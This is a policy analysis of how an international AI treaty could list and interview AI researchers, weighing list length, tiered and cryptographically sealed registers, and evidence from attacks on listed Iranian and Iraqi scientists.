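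Access to compute is easier to check, since computing centres keep records of their users. But it is a poor measure of what a person knows, and a list based on it would cover climate scientists who use large clusters. The professor's eight H100s fall below the limit, but at 40% efficiency they could reach 10²² FLOP, the MIRI draft's threshold for requiring approval, in about 36 days. Reaching the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about ten years. Lowering the limit to eight chips would put the professor on the list, but inspectors couldn't reliably find clusters that small.

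Listing people only after they work for a declared developer gives the most sensible results. The student goes on the list after 30 days, like any other new member of a project. If they never led part of a run, they could come off six months after leaving, well before they finish their doctorate. The professor would go on the list only if they joined a controlled project, as Roth did.

A volunteer who approves changes to a public software library may know a lot about how large training runs fail. The PyTorch bug that the GPT-4.5 team ran into, for example, was in free software. But the volunteer doesn't control anyone's training run, because each AI developer decides which version of the library to install. If a developer gave the volunteer access to its cluster to find a bug, the volunteer would be working on the run and should be listed after 30 days of that work, paid or not.

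This rule should also treat the people who operate a decentralised training network as the developer if the combined run is above 10²² FLOP, however small each machine is. Otherwise a project could avoid declaring any staff by training on thousands of home computers.

States could deal with other academics without sending their names abroad. Article IX of the MIRI draft would require each government to set up a secure way for researchers to report accidental discoveries. If the professor stumbled on a method that made training ten times cheaper, they could report it there before publishing. They would be more likely to report it if doing so didn't automatically put them on an international list.

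A list would do little to stop a professor working alone on eight chips. But if a government suspected that another state had recruited several such academics for a secret project, the government could nominate them for the list.

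## How does the length of the list affect its usefulness?

Of the rules compared so far, an experience threshold might give a few hundred names, a rule that covers everyone on a declared run several thousand, and a rule based on research topic tens of thousands. A longer list leaves out fewer people who matter, but inspectors have time to interview only some of the people on it, and every extra name has drawbacks.

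### How many people could be on it?

In their notes on Article IX, Scher and colleagues estimate the sizes of five groups. They think hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. They call this a common belief, and the only support they give is Luan's guess of under 150. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000. They estimate that relevant hardware companies employ around a million people, and that at least several million people, perhaps tens of millions, have some basic technical knowledge of AI.

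The figure of 5,000 matters most for a treaty. It starts from the names in six public documents about models.

| Model | Developer | Names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 559 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 168 |
| Total | | 2,708 |

Anthropic and xAI don't publish enough detail to count their relevant staff, and other companies may also have the necessary talent, so Scher and colleagues round the total up to 5,000. This allowance for uncounted people makes up nearly half of the estimate.

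The counted half has problems too. The documents date from 2024 and 2025, so a researcher who worked on Llama 3 and then moved to OpenAI could appear twice. Google supplies 42% of the names, perhaps partly because it credits people generously. Baker and colleagues also counted "core" contributors for three models and found 712 of 1,254 for Gemini (57%), 222 of 529 for Llama 3 (42%) and 85 of 287 for GPT-4 (30%). They warn that the companies don't define these terms consistently. A list of only core contributors might be half as long.

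The teams have probably grown since then. DeepSeek credited 318 people for V4 in 2026, 60% more than for V3, although some of them had already left. If the other five teams had grown as fast, the six lists would now total about 4,300. Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees, according to the study of consultancies, and if half of them are technical, adding them brings the total above 5,000, not counting xAI, Amazon or Microsoft. A total between 5,000 and 10,000 seems reasonable for late 2026, but this assumes that DeepSeek's growth is typical. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of all the researchers relevant to frontier AI, which would include many people outside the top companies.

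The larger figures are much rougher. If the 70,000 comes from adding up attendance at several conferences, someone who went to three of them counts three times. More than half of the hardware employees work for Samsung (263,000) or Huawei (208,000), which also make phones. To estimate how many people have basic AI knowledge, Scher and colleagues cite 8 million users of Hugging Face, 4.8 million students of a popular online course and 47 million professional software developers. A treaty that covered everyone who "could work on AI" might have to include most of these people.

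### The chance of reaching a witness

Adding people who witnessed no violation to the list makes a fixed number of random interviews less likely to reach a witness. Suppose the list has N people, k of whom witnessed a violation, and inspectors interview n people at random. They will reach nk/N witnesses on average, and the chance that they miss every witness is roughly (1 − n/N)^k.

The table assumes 500 interviews and 20 witnesses, all of them on the list.

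| People on the list | Witnesses reached on average | Chance of reaching at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 20 | 100% |
| 5,000 | 2 | 88% |
| 70,000 | 0.14 | 13% |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |

If 20 people on a list are witnesses, inspectors need to interview about 11% of the list to have a 90% chance of reaching one, whatever the list's length. That is about 540 interviews for a list of 5,000 and 7,600 for a list of 70,000. A team that does two interviews a day for 200 days a year completes 400, so covering the longer list in a year would take 19 teams.

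The number of witnesses matters just as much. If only five people on a list of 5,000 know about the violation, 500 interviews have a 41% chance of reaching one of them. If 100 people on a list of 70,000 know, the same number of interviews has a 51% chance. A state can deliberately reduce the number of witnesses. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists secrecy and a small organisation as the obvious ways to evade whistleblowers, and both would also help a state evade interviews.

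If inspectors draw a new random sample of 500 people each year for three years, the chance of reaching at least one of the 20 witnesses rises to almost 100% for the list of 5,000 and to 35% for the list of 70,000. However, a secret project might finish in less than three years.

So far the short list looks best, but only because every witness in the model is on it. Suppose a treaty lists the 500 most senior researchers, and a state runs its secret project with 20 capable people who are not on the list. Inspectors could interview all 500 without reaching anyone who knew about the project.

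Adding names improves the odds of interviewing a witness only if witnesses are more common among the new people than among those already listed. Suppose the list of 5,000, which includes 20 witnesses, gains 1,000 data-centre technicians, 30 of whom saw servers arrive at a site that was supposed to be closed. The same 500 interviews would then reach about four witnesses on average, up from two. Adding 65,000 conference-goers who had seen nothing would instead cut the chance of reaching at least one witness from 88% to 13%.

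A dishonest state could therefore hide its witnesses by declaring too many people. If it added 45,000 irrelevant software developers to the list of 5,000, the chance of reaching at least one of the 20 witnesses would drop to 18%, even though every name on the list would be genuine. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) discusses a similar tactic, in which a state overwhelms the verification system with complicated declarations, and suggests limiting how many a state may submit. For a list of people, exact categories would help more than a limit on the total, because inspectors could then ignore the developers and draw from the AI companies' staff.

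### What a witness will say

A witness may reveal nothing in an interview. Suppose each witness interviewed has a 10% chance of revealing the violation, on purpose or by mistake. With the list of 500, inspectors interview all 20 witnesses and have an 88% chance of learning about the violation. The chance falls to 18% with a list of 5,000 and to about 1% with a list of 70,000.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if each witness's chance of telling the truth were independent of the others'. In a secret state project, the same security service would have vetted all 20 and, as Harack and colleagues point out, could threaten them or their families. A treaty can oblige people to tell the truth, but that gives inspectors little reason to believe them. If the vetting worked, the chance of a truthful answer might be close to zero for all 20, and interviewing more of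 them would hardly help.

Better lie detection would make every interview more valuable. The CIA and the NSA require polygraph tests for all their staff, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that these tests are reliable for screening. A longer list would also produce more false alarms. If a test caught 80% of liars and wrongly flagged 5% of honest people, testing everyone on a list of 5,000 that included 20 liars would flag 16 liars and 249 honest people. On a list of 70,000 with the same 20 liars, it would flag 16 liars and about 3,500 honest people. Scher thinks even a weak signal could be worth following up, but few agencies could follow up on 3,500. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

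Inspectors don't have to find people who volunteer information. Wasil and colleagues cite three whistleblowers who revealed that the American brokerage Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day of its customers' money. The firm paid $415 million to settle the case, and the three received $83 million between them. If they had been on a list of 5,000 people, interviewing 500 at random would have had only a 27% chance of reaching any of them. A reward scheme also works for people who are on no list, so a treaty with such a scheme can have a shorter list.

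### What else grows with the list

A longer list makes it harder to track where people work, even if a computer does the tracking. Suppose a fifth of the people on a list change jobs each year, and 20 of them join a secret project. On a list of 500, inspectors would have 100 moves to look into, and one in five would lead to the project. On a list of 5,000 it would be one in 50, and on a list of 70,000 one in 700. Inspectors would have to check the other moves too, though most would have ordinary explanations.

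A longer list also contains more honest mistakes. If 1% of entries are wrong or missing, a list of 500 has five errors and a list of 70,000 has 700. A state that deliberately left ten engineers off the longer list could easily claim that the omissions were honest mistakes. That claim would be much harder to believe on the shorter list, especially if all ten had worked on the same kind of training.

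How much privacy people lose depends on what happens to them once they are listed. Monitoring software on a work computer is far more intrusive than an annual email about the rules. Scher warns that some of the proposed mechanisms could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A long list with vague criteria would make this easier, because few people would notice if a government added an academic it considered troublesome to a list of 70,000 names.

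Long lists reveal more secrets too. Even a short list tells a rival whom to recruit, but a list of all 2,000 technical staff at a company, with their roles, also shows how the company divides its effort, and an updated version shows when it moves 40 people onto something new. For a military laboratory, Harack and colleagues think that even a person's home or workplace could be sensitive. They also expect that any system with full access to key people's activities would be an extremely attractive target for spies. (Being named can put people in physical danger as well.)

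### Dividing the list into tiers

A treaty could require the names of people in a small group, let inspectors request records on a larger group, and require only a headcount for everyone else.

| Tier | Who might be in it | What the state provides | How inspectors would use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names | People above the experience threshold, plus key managers and outside evaluators; several hundred | Names, roles and employers | Interview any of them and check job changes |
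| Records on request | Other staff who work on declared runs; several thousand | Entries that inspectors can open as needed | Open a random sample and interview some of those people |
| Headcounts | Guards, cleaners and most vendor staff | Numbers by category and site | Compare them with buildings, badge records and earlier years |

Tiers let inspectors focus on the people most likely to know something without ignoring everyone else. Suppose 400 of the 5,000 are in the top tier, including eight of the 20 witnesses. If inspectors interview 200 people from the top tier and 300 from the other 4,600, they will reach nearly five witnesses on average, and almost certainly at least one. If they drew all 500 at random from the whole list, they would reach two on average.

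A state that knew this would keep everyone in the top tier unaware of the project. If all 20 witnesses were in the lower tier, the 300 interviews there would have a 74% chance of reaching at least one, compared with 88% for a random draw and zero for interviewing only the top tier. Inspectors should therefore always interview some people in the lower tier, even if most of those interviews reveal nothing useful.

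The middle tier could protect names with digital fingerprints, like the vendor roster, but with a separate one for each of the 4,600 people. Each fingerprint would be made with a random code so that nobody could guess the name behind it. Inspectors would choose 300 entries at random, and the state would have to reveal them and show that they matched their fingerprints. The other 4,300 names would stay secret. Harack and colleagues call this technique cryptographic escrow. They warn that an escrow nobody ever opens could contain false entries, so the random choice is essential.

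Inspectors would need to take more care when requesting a particular person's record, because the request would show the company whom they suspected. They could conceal their interest in one engineer by asking for the records of everyone who worked at a site in March, for example. The company could also try to move an important person down a tier, just as it could move one into an exempt job. Records of who controlled a training run would help inspectors catch either move.

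The 70,000 conference-goers could stay off all three tiers. Scher suggests teaching high-risk researchers the rules and how to report violations. A government could cheaply extend this teaching to the whole field through universities and conferences, without having to send the conference-goers' names abroad.

### Can a state prove that its list is complete?

Sealed entries let inspectors check the people a state has declared, but they don't reveal anyone the state has left out. Harack and colleagues regard this as a basic weakness of monitoring people. A state can give a convincing account of a known team's work by opening its offices and records to inspectors, but it can't show that no other team exists. Even if AI systems watched every key employee all day, the state would still have to prove that no one else could break the agreement.

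A longer list doesn't solve the problem of proving that no one has been left out. A state would have to prove this whether it declared 5,000 people or 70,000.

Harack and colleagues, including Scher, think the effort might be better directed at hardware. They consider it comparatively easy to account for all the most advanced AI chips, but extremely difficult to account for everyone who could know a particular fact. The supply of chips is finite, so each one that inspectors locate leaves fewer for a secret project. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Engineers, by contrast, can come from any good university, and some teach themselves.

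Large data centres are also few. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips. There are certainly more now, but a list of them would still be shorter than most useful lists of people. People are also harder to track because they can resign and move abroad.

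However, nobody has a complete list of the hardware either. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Epoch AI has identified which buildings house just 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. Satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. If better algorithms let a violator manage with fewer chips, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of enforcement to fail.

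Monitoring people would also get harder, because a small site employs fewer of them. The gaps in hardware accounting are a good reason to want a second source of evidence, but they don't make a list of people any more complete.

Baker and colleagues suggest that if a company sends inspectors an incomplete group of employees, its members could report who is missing. Suppose a company leaves an engineer off a list of 5,000, and 15 people on the list work with that engineer. If inspectors interview 500 people on the list and ask each to name their closest colleagues, they have a 79% chance of speaking to at least one of the 15. With 70,000 names on the list, the chance falls to 10%. Interviews work well when a company hides some of its known staff, but they fail if the state recruits people who have never worked with anyone on the list.

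A list can also help inspectors when it is false. Harack and colleagues recommend building agreements around declarations, because inspectors then only need to find a discrepancy to show that something is wrong. If they discover an unlisted pretraining engineer at a military site, they don't have to prove what the engineer was training. The state's failure to declare that person is itself a breach and a good reason to demand access to the site. Without a list, the state could claim that the engineer was doing something harmless, such as weather forecasting.

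How strongly a missing name suggests a violation depends on the length of the list and the wording of the rule. One name missing from 70,000 is probably a clerical error. Leaving out someone who had the authority to stop a large training run is much harder to excuse. A treaty could give states 30 days to correct ordinary mistakes and treat an omission from the top tier as a breach unless the state can explain it.

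Harack and colleagues also show how two imperfect checks can support each other. If the checks are independent, a violator with a 20% chance of getting past one and a 5% chance of getting past the other has a 1% chance of getting past both. Chip monitoring and interviews are partly independent, because hacking a sensor doesn't change what a technician tells an interviewer. Baker and colleagues point out that the people a violator would need to defeat the sensors are also possible witnesses. But a government that controls both the data centre and its employees might defeat the two checks together, and its chance of getting past both could then be much closer to 5% than to 1%.

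These replies work much better for known companies than for secret state projects. Harack and colleagues similarly expect whistleblower schemes to be useful in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not for militaries or secret government work. Other researchers also seem doubtful about tracking individuals. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found whistleblower protection in five and interviews or other human intelligence in four. Only two, both with Scher as lead author, included monitoring where researchers work.

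## Does being named on a list put scientists at risk?

Attackers have killed several scientists named on public government lists, most of them in Iran. That doesn't prove the lists led to their deaths, because governments tend to list people who matter to a weapons programme, and an enemy would look for the same people anyway.

### The Iranian record

In March 2007 the UN Security Council extended its sanctions on Iran's nuclear and missile programmes through resolution 1747. *The List established and maintained pursuant to Security Council res. 1737 (2006)* (UN Security Council, 2025) shows that the resolution added 15 people. Seven were officers of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological army, and most of the others ran nuclear sites or missile companies. The Council described only two as scientists, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, and attackers later targeted both.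 Abbasi-Davani survived a car bomb in November 2010. Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's nuclear weapons programme, died in 2020 in an ambush with a remote-controlled machine gun.

Two out of two is weaker evidence against the list than it seems, because scientists who weren't on it were attacked too. Masoud Alimohammadi, Majid Shahriari, Darioush Rezaeinejad and Mostafa Ahmadi-Roshan all died in attacks between January 2010 and January 2012, and none of them appears on the UN list. *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran* (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011) also reports a disputed death from 2007, which Iranian authorities attributed to a gas leak and a private American intelligence firm attributed to Mossad, Israel's spy service.

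The largest group died in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran. The most careful count, in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, identifies 19 people. The Israeli military named 11 of them as senior nuclear scientists, and a good deal of evidence connects those 11 to weapons work. The other eight names come from Iranian media and are much less certain. One was the wife of a scientist among the 11. Another was an AI researcher who died after a building across from his home exploded, and he may not have been a target.

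Other counts fall in between. *Names of nuclear scientists killed in Israeli attacks on Iran revealed* (Baghishov, 2025) lists 13 scientists, and *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* (Jordan and Whitlark) gives at least 14. Eleven is the safest figure for scientists Israel deliberately killed, and 19 is probably too high.

Seven of the 11 had been under UN or American sanctions before they died, but only Abbasi-Davani had been on the UN list. At least three were among 14 people whom the US Treasury listed together in March 2019. The order of events varies a lot between cases.

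| Person | Public listing | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani | UN 2007, US 2012 | Survived in 2010, killed in June 2025 |
| Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | UN 2007 | Killed in 2020 |
| The four killed in 2010–2012 | Not on the UN list | Killed in 2010, 2011 and 2012 |
| Asghar Hashemitabar | US 2019 | Killed in June 2025 |
| Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber | US May 2025 | Killed in June 2025 |
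| Ali Fouladvand | US October 2025 | Survived in June 2025, killed in March 2026 |

Fouladvand's case is the most useful for separating cause from correlation. He was head of research at SPND, the defence organisation that succeeded Iran's earlier weapons programme. Iran International's *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026) reports that he survived an attack in June 2025 that killed his wife. The United States put him on its list nearly four months later, so that listing can't have caused the first attack.

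### Did the attackers need a list?

Israel had better information than any sanctions list contained. In 2018 its agents stole Iran's nuclear archive from Tehran, including minutes of meetings and a photograph of one of the scientists later killed, taken at a weapons test. The American listings came later, in March 2019. A shared interest in the same old weapons project would therefore produce a strong overlap between the people listed and the people killed, even if Israel never consulted the American list.

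An Israeli commander said in Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026) that analysts mapped about 100 scientists, picked out the most valuable, and then worked out how to hit each one "up to the level of an apartment in Tehran". *Killing the 'brain trust'* (Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues, 2026) reports that they cut the 100 to roughly a dozen and used decades of espionage to compile dossiers on each man's work, movements and home. The United States added Seddighi Saber to its list only in May 2025, but according to To Vima's *Inside ‘Operation Narnia,’ the Daring Attack Israel Feared It Couldn’t Pull Off*, 120 Israeli officials had already drawn up the targets, including scientists, at a meeting in November 2024.

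Finding people also took current surveillance, because a published list would not show where they were on a given day. Airwars, which documents civilian deaths in war, quotes a BBC source as saying that Hashemitabar had returned to a guarded safe house an hour and a half before a drone hit it. Seddighi Saber was away when Israel struck his home in the opening wave, but the strike killed his 17-year-old son. Eleven days later, Israel killed Seddighi Saber at a relative's house about 200 miles away.

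People near the targets had even less warning. Mekhennet and colleagues verified 71 civilian casualties in five of the strikes. Neighbours of Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi, a physicist and university president, told Frontline they hadn't known he was important to the government, although he had been under American sanctions for years. A listed person's family and neighbours share the danger without having agreed to it.

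The lists may still have done harm. Publicly accusing someone of weapons work may make it easier for a government to justify killing them, and news reports of the deaths often mentioned that the victims were under sanctions. Lists can also help to frighten people. The Institute for Science and International Security says that Israel threatened a far larger group of scientists on social media during the war and offered rewards to informants.

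The way Israel chose its targets also resembles the way a treaty might choose names. Its analysts started with a large field and looked for the people Iran would find hardest to replace. The 11 had an average age of 60, and at least six had been senior managers at SPND. An AI treaty with an experience threshold would similarly identify people who are hard to replace, and anyone who read the list could use it without Israel's decades of espionage. The danger is therefore probably greatest from less capable attackers, such as smaller states or extremist groups, that would struggle to select targets themselves.

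### Iran's accusation against the inspectors

Iran has repeatedly blamed the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspection agency, for exposing its scientists. In November 2011 its envoy wrote to the agency's head that publishing names in a report on Iran's nuclear work had made those people targets. Kreider and Momtaz found that the report named one scientist and referred to researchers at three universities without naming them. The agency declined to comment on the claim.

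After Ahmadi-Roshan's death in January 2012, a senior Iranian diplomat told the Security Council that the killers had probably used the UN sanctions list and IAEA interviews to identify scientists, RFE/RL reported. The diplomat also said that Ahmadi-Roshan had recently met inspectors. An IAEA spokeswoman replied that the agency had not released his name and added, "We do not know him," according to the Otago Daily Times' *Watchdog rejects Iran accusation over scientist's killing* (2012). Ahmadi-Roshan wasn't on the sanctions list, so that part of the accusation has no support in his case. An individual inspector could still have leaked his name, but Iran hasn't published evidence of this.

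A newer version of the charge appeared on 10 June 2025, three days before Israel attacked Iran. TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran* repeats a report by Iran's Fars news agency, based on an unnamed intelligence source, that the IAEA had given Israel the names of scientists who were later assassinated. This accusation remains unproven. The Jerusalem Post (2025) reported that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, has called Iranian accusations of collusion "lies", but he was answering a different claim, about nuclear sites.

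Information does escape from inspection bodies, though. In November 2012 hackers published contact details for more than 100 scientists associated with the IAEA. DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012) reports that the details came from an old server the agency had shut down some time earlier. Names can also reach the press. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the Associated Press reported in 2011 that Iran had identified Hashemitabar to the IAEA as working in its nuclear programme but had refused to let inspectors question him. He died thirteen years after that report, and the United States had listed him in the meantime, so there is little reason to blame the disclosure for his death. But a state can't assume that a name it gives to inspectors will stay confidential.

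An older case also gives reason for distrust. In 1999 American officials acknowledged to newspapers that the United States had used UNSCOM, the UN's earlier inspection body in Iraq, to help eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials would conduct some interviews themselves, so the rival government would learn the names without a leak.

### Iraqi scientists after 2003

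Before the American invasion in 2003, Iraq gave inspectors the names of hundreds of weapons personnel, and several hundred Iraqi academics died violently in the years that followed. The deaths are hard to link to the declarations. The dead included doctors, historians and lawyers who had no part in any weapons programme. Gunmen killed academics for their sect, their politics or their former membership of Saddam Hussein's party, and kidnappers took others for ransom. Many Iraqis blamed Mossad, but most of the murders remain unsolved. Without comparing the names Iraq declared with the names of the dead, the killings provide very little evidence about the risk of being declared.

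Talking to investigators may have been more dangerous than being named on a list. David Kay, who led the American search for Iraqi weapons, said in October 2003 that an Iraqi scientist had been shot dead within hours of meeting a member of the search team, and that another had survived a shooting. The timing suggests that the first scientist was killed for the meeting, but doesn't prove it. Someone watching the scientist's home could have found out about the meeting without a list.

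One list did directly affect scientists named on it. In April 2003 the US military issued playing cards showing the 55 Iraqis it most wanted to capture. They included Amir al-Saadi, a chemist who had dealt with the UN inspectors on Iraq's behalf, and Huda Ammash, a microbiologist. The Americans held both and eventually released them without trial. A treaty declaration is not meant to be a list of people to arrest, as the cards were, but an occupying army or a new government could use it as one.

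### Threats to AI companies

AI staff have already had to think about their safety. WIRED reported that in November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco offices to stay inside because it believed a man formerly associated with the protest group Stop AI wanted to harm its staff. Its security team advised people to take off their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. Stop AI said that the man was no longer part of the group and that it was committed to non-violence.

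In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home and then threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. According to federal prosecutors, he was carrying a document that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and gave what appeared to be names and addresses of executives and investors.

According to prosecutors, the man had put together his own list. Most people who follow AI could name a few chief executives, so naming them in a treaty would add little to the danger they already face. It could add more for an infrastructure engineer who is unknown outside the company. Security advice such as taking off a badge works only if strangers can't otherwise tell who works there.

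Two incidents at one company are not enough to estimate the risk to AI staff in general. The Iranian cases are also a poor guide to how often attacks happen, because Israel and Iran were enemies and eventually at war. They are more relevant to what might happen if a state saw a rival's AI programme as a threat to its survival. CNN quoted an Israeli security source in 2026 as saying that every link in Iran's nuclear production chain was a target, including "people working in laboratories".

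### What an official list would add

Thousands of AI researchers have already put their names on model reports. Listing their names again would reveal little, but other details recorded with them could reveal much more.

| Information | Usually public? | What an official entry would add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name and field | Yes, for authors of papers and reports | Names of staff who never publish |
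| Current employer | Often, on social media or a personal page | Confirmation, with regular updates |
| Rank or authority over a training run | Rarely | An official judgement that this person matters |
| Place of work | Sometimes a city, seldom a building | A place where someone could wait for them |

Rank is probably the most valuable information for a recruiter or spy, because outsiders can't easily tell from an alphabetical list of 300 names who matters most to the work. Location matters more to someone planning violence. A declaration can leave out home addresses, and inspectors could arrange interviews through the employer without knowing which building an engineer works in on a given day.

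Sanctions lists contain personal details because border guards and banks must identify the right person. The UN list gives dates of birth and passport numbers for many of its 43 people, and one entry includes a street address. A treaty list modelled on these entries would include details that the treaty's inspectors don't need.

### Harms without violence

A listed scientist is much more likely to be recruited by a rival than assassinated. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Mark Zuckerberg had spent months compiling a list of the best AI researchers for Meta to hire. Companies can evidently compile such lists from papers and gossip, but an official list would save them effort and correct their mistakes. Some listed people would welcome the attention, but it might be unwelcome to their employers and to governments that regard them as a national asset.

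Spies would also want the list. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets for the benefit of China. Prosecutors said a Chinese company had offered him a job as its chief technology officer while he was still at Google. The company found him without a treaty list, but a ranked list could help an intelligence service choose whom to approach, bribe or hack first. Publishing names can also intimidate the people named. Ynet's *Iran publishes alleged leak of Israeli nuclear sites, experts and secret files* describes an Iranian claim to have revealed the identities of 189 Israeli nuclear and military experts. Outsiders could not verify the claim.

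The greater risk may come from a person's own government. Once officials consider someone critical, they have a reason to keep that person in the country, as China's reported travel controls suggest. They may also watch the person's friends or discourage a move to a foreign employer. Even protection can feel much like confinement, since guards can also stop the person from leaving. A government that fears what someone will tell inspectors has another reason to pressure them, and it would know from the treaty whom the inspectors want to see.

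Foreign governments can also restrict travel. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1747* (2007) required states to report when a listed person entered or passed through their territory, and later resolutions imposed travel bans (UN Security Council, 2012). Unlike the UN list, a treaty declaration would not be meant for imposing such measures, but a visa officer who saw "high-risk" beside an AI researcher's name might still refuse the application. The treaty should forbid members from using the declaration for visas, sanctions or criminal investigations unrelated to a violation.

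How much being listed harms a scientist's career depends on where they work. Abbasi-Davani won a national award for professors in the year the UN listed him, and became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation three months after the attempt on his life. Foreign hostility may even have helped his career in Iran. Being listed could do more harm to an AI researcher who wants to collaborate with universities in several countries, especially if employers assume that a listed person has done something wrong.

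Errors on a list can last for years. When UN sanctions on Iran came back into force in September 2025, the restored list still included Fakhrizadeh and General Qasem Soleimani, who had both died in 2020. It also gave two members of the Revolutionary Guard the same pair of passport numbers, in opposite order. An engineer whose entry was wrong would need a right to see and correct it.

### Keeping the list at home

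Harack and colleagues describe a conflict between transparency and security, since the openness a state needs to prove compliance may make it less secure. Scher and colleagues also accept that verification could leak sensitive information. A shorter list exposes fewer people, but those on it still need protection.

The simplest arrangement is for the host state to hold the register. Inspectors would read it in a secure room, without phones and without making copies, and the state would record who opened which entries. This would prevent a leak from the verifying body's servers, such as the one the IAEA had in 2012. It wouldn't stop an inspector from memorizing a few names, or the host state from misusing the register.

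Government personnel files can also be stolen. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management announced that hackers had stolen records from background checks on 21.5 million people. A register of AI staff would be far smaller but arguably more interesting to hackers, so the state should keep it off any network and separate from payroll and tax records.

Coded identifiers such as "Engineer 417" would let inspectors work without names until they had a reason to ask for one. But a code protects nobody if the rest of the entry is too specific. If Engineer 417 leads pretraining at a known company and started in March, a colleague could identify them immediately, and a stranger might be able to do so using a networking site. Listing broad job categories, and start dates only by quarter, would make identification harder.

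A permanent code lets inspectors follow a person from one employer to another, but after three years the career history attached to it may match only one person in the world. Issuing new codes every quarter would prevent this, but inspectors would then have to ask the host state which old and new codes belonged to the same person. It may be reasonable to keep permanent codes for the few people above an experience threshold, whose job changes matter most, and replace everyone else's regularly.

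### How a cryptographic commitment works

The digital fingerprints that could seal the middle tier of a list are called commitments because they fix an entry without revealing it. They rely on a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a number of fixed length. Nobody knows a practical way to run a good hash function backwards or to find two texts that give the same result. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a number 256 binary digits long.

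For each person, the procedure would go as follows:

1. The state writes a record *m* in an agreed format, with the person's name, employer, role and the date.
2. It generates a random secret number *r*, also 256 binary digits long, and uses it for this record only.
3. It joins the two and calculates the commitment *c* = H(*r*, *m*), where H is the hash function.
4. It sends *c* to the verifying body and keeps *r* and *m*.
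5. If inspectors later select this entry, the state gives them *r* and *m*. They repeat the calculation and check that the result is *c*.

The state can't swap in a different engineer at step 5, because it would have to find another record and secret that produced the same *c*. The inspectors can't work out the name before step 5, because they don't have *r*.

The secret number *r* is essential. If the state hashed only the name, an outsider could hash the name of everyone who had ever attended a large AI conference and look for matches. Adding the employer and role would hardly help, because 70,000 names, 200 employers and 50 roles make 700 million combinations, and a modern graphics card can calculate billions of SHA-256 hashes per second. With *r* included, the outsider would also have to try about 10⁷⁷ possible values for every combination, which no computer could do.

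Each entry needs its own secret. If the state used one secret for the whole list, opening a single entry would reveal it, and inspectors could then guess the other names as easily as if there were no secret. The state must also store the secrets safely. A government that wanted to hide someone could claim to have lost the *r* for that person's entry, so the treaty should treat an entry the state cannot open as an undeclared person.

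Sending thousands of separate commitments reveals how many people are on the list and, if the state reuses them, how many entries change each month. A hash tree avoids most of this. The state hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single number remains, which is all it has to send. To show that one entry belongs to a list of 4,600, it would reveal that entry and about 13 other hashes, enough for inspectors to recalculate the final number. Inspectors would still need to know the total to choose entries at random, but the final number wouldn't reveal it to a newspaper or a hacker.

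Cryptographic commitments protect only people whose entries stay closed. Once inspectors open an entry, they learn the name, and that can't be undone. The host state always knows who is on its list, so commitments don't protect anyone from coercion by that state.

### Safer interviews

That protection has to come from the way inspectors conduct interviews. Resolution 1441 allowed them to question Iraqis without an official present and to take them and their families out of the country. In January 2003 Blix told the Security Council that inspectors had asked 11 people for private interviews in Baghdad, and all had insisted on having an Iraqi official there or meeting at a government office. They may have wanted a witness who could confirm that they had revealed nothing.

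A right to a private interview is of little use if exercising it looks disloyal. A treaty should therefore require privacy for everyone the inspectors select, so that no engineer has to ask for it. Letting the researcher's own government observe, as the MIRI draft does, would discourage anyone from reporting that government. An independent lawyer could observe instead, to prevent abuse by foreign officials without reporting back to the state.

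Some people would need to leave their country. The verifying body could promise residence abroad to a witness who revealed a serious violation, and to the witness's close relatives. It would have to bring the relatives to safety before it acted on the information, because the government might work out from a surprise inspection who had talked. A large state could still refuse to let them leave. Inspectors should tell witnesses this before the interview begins, and shouldn't promise safety they can't provide.
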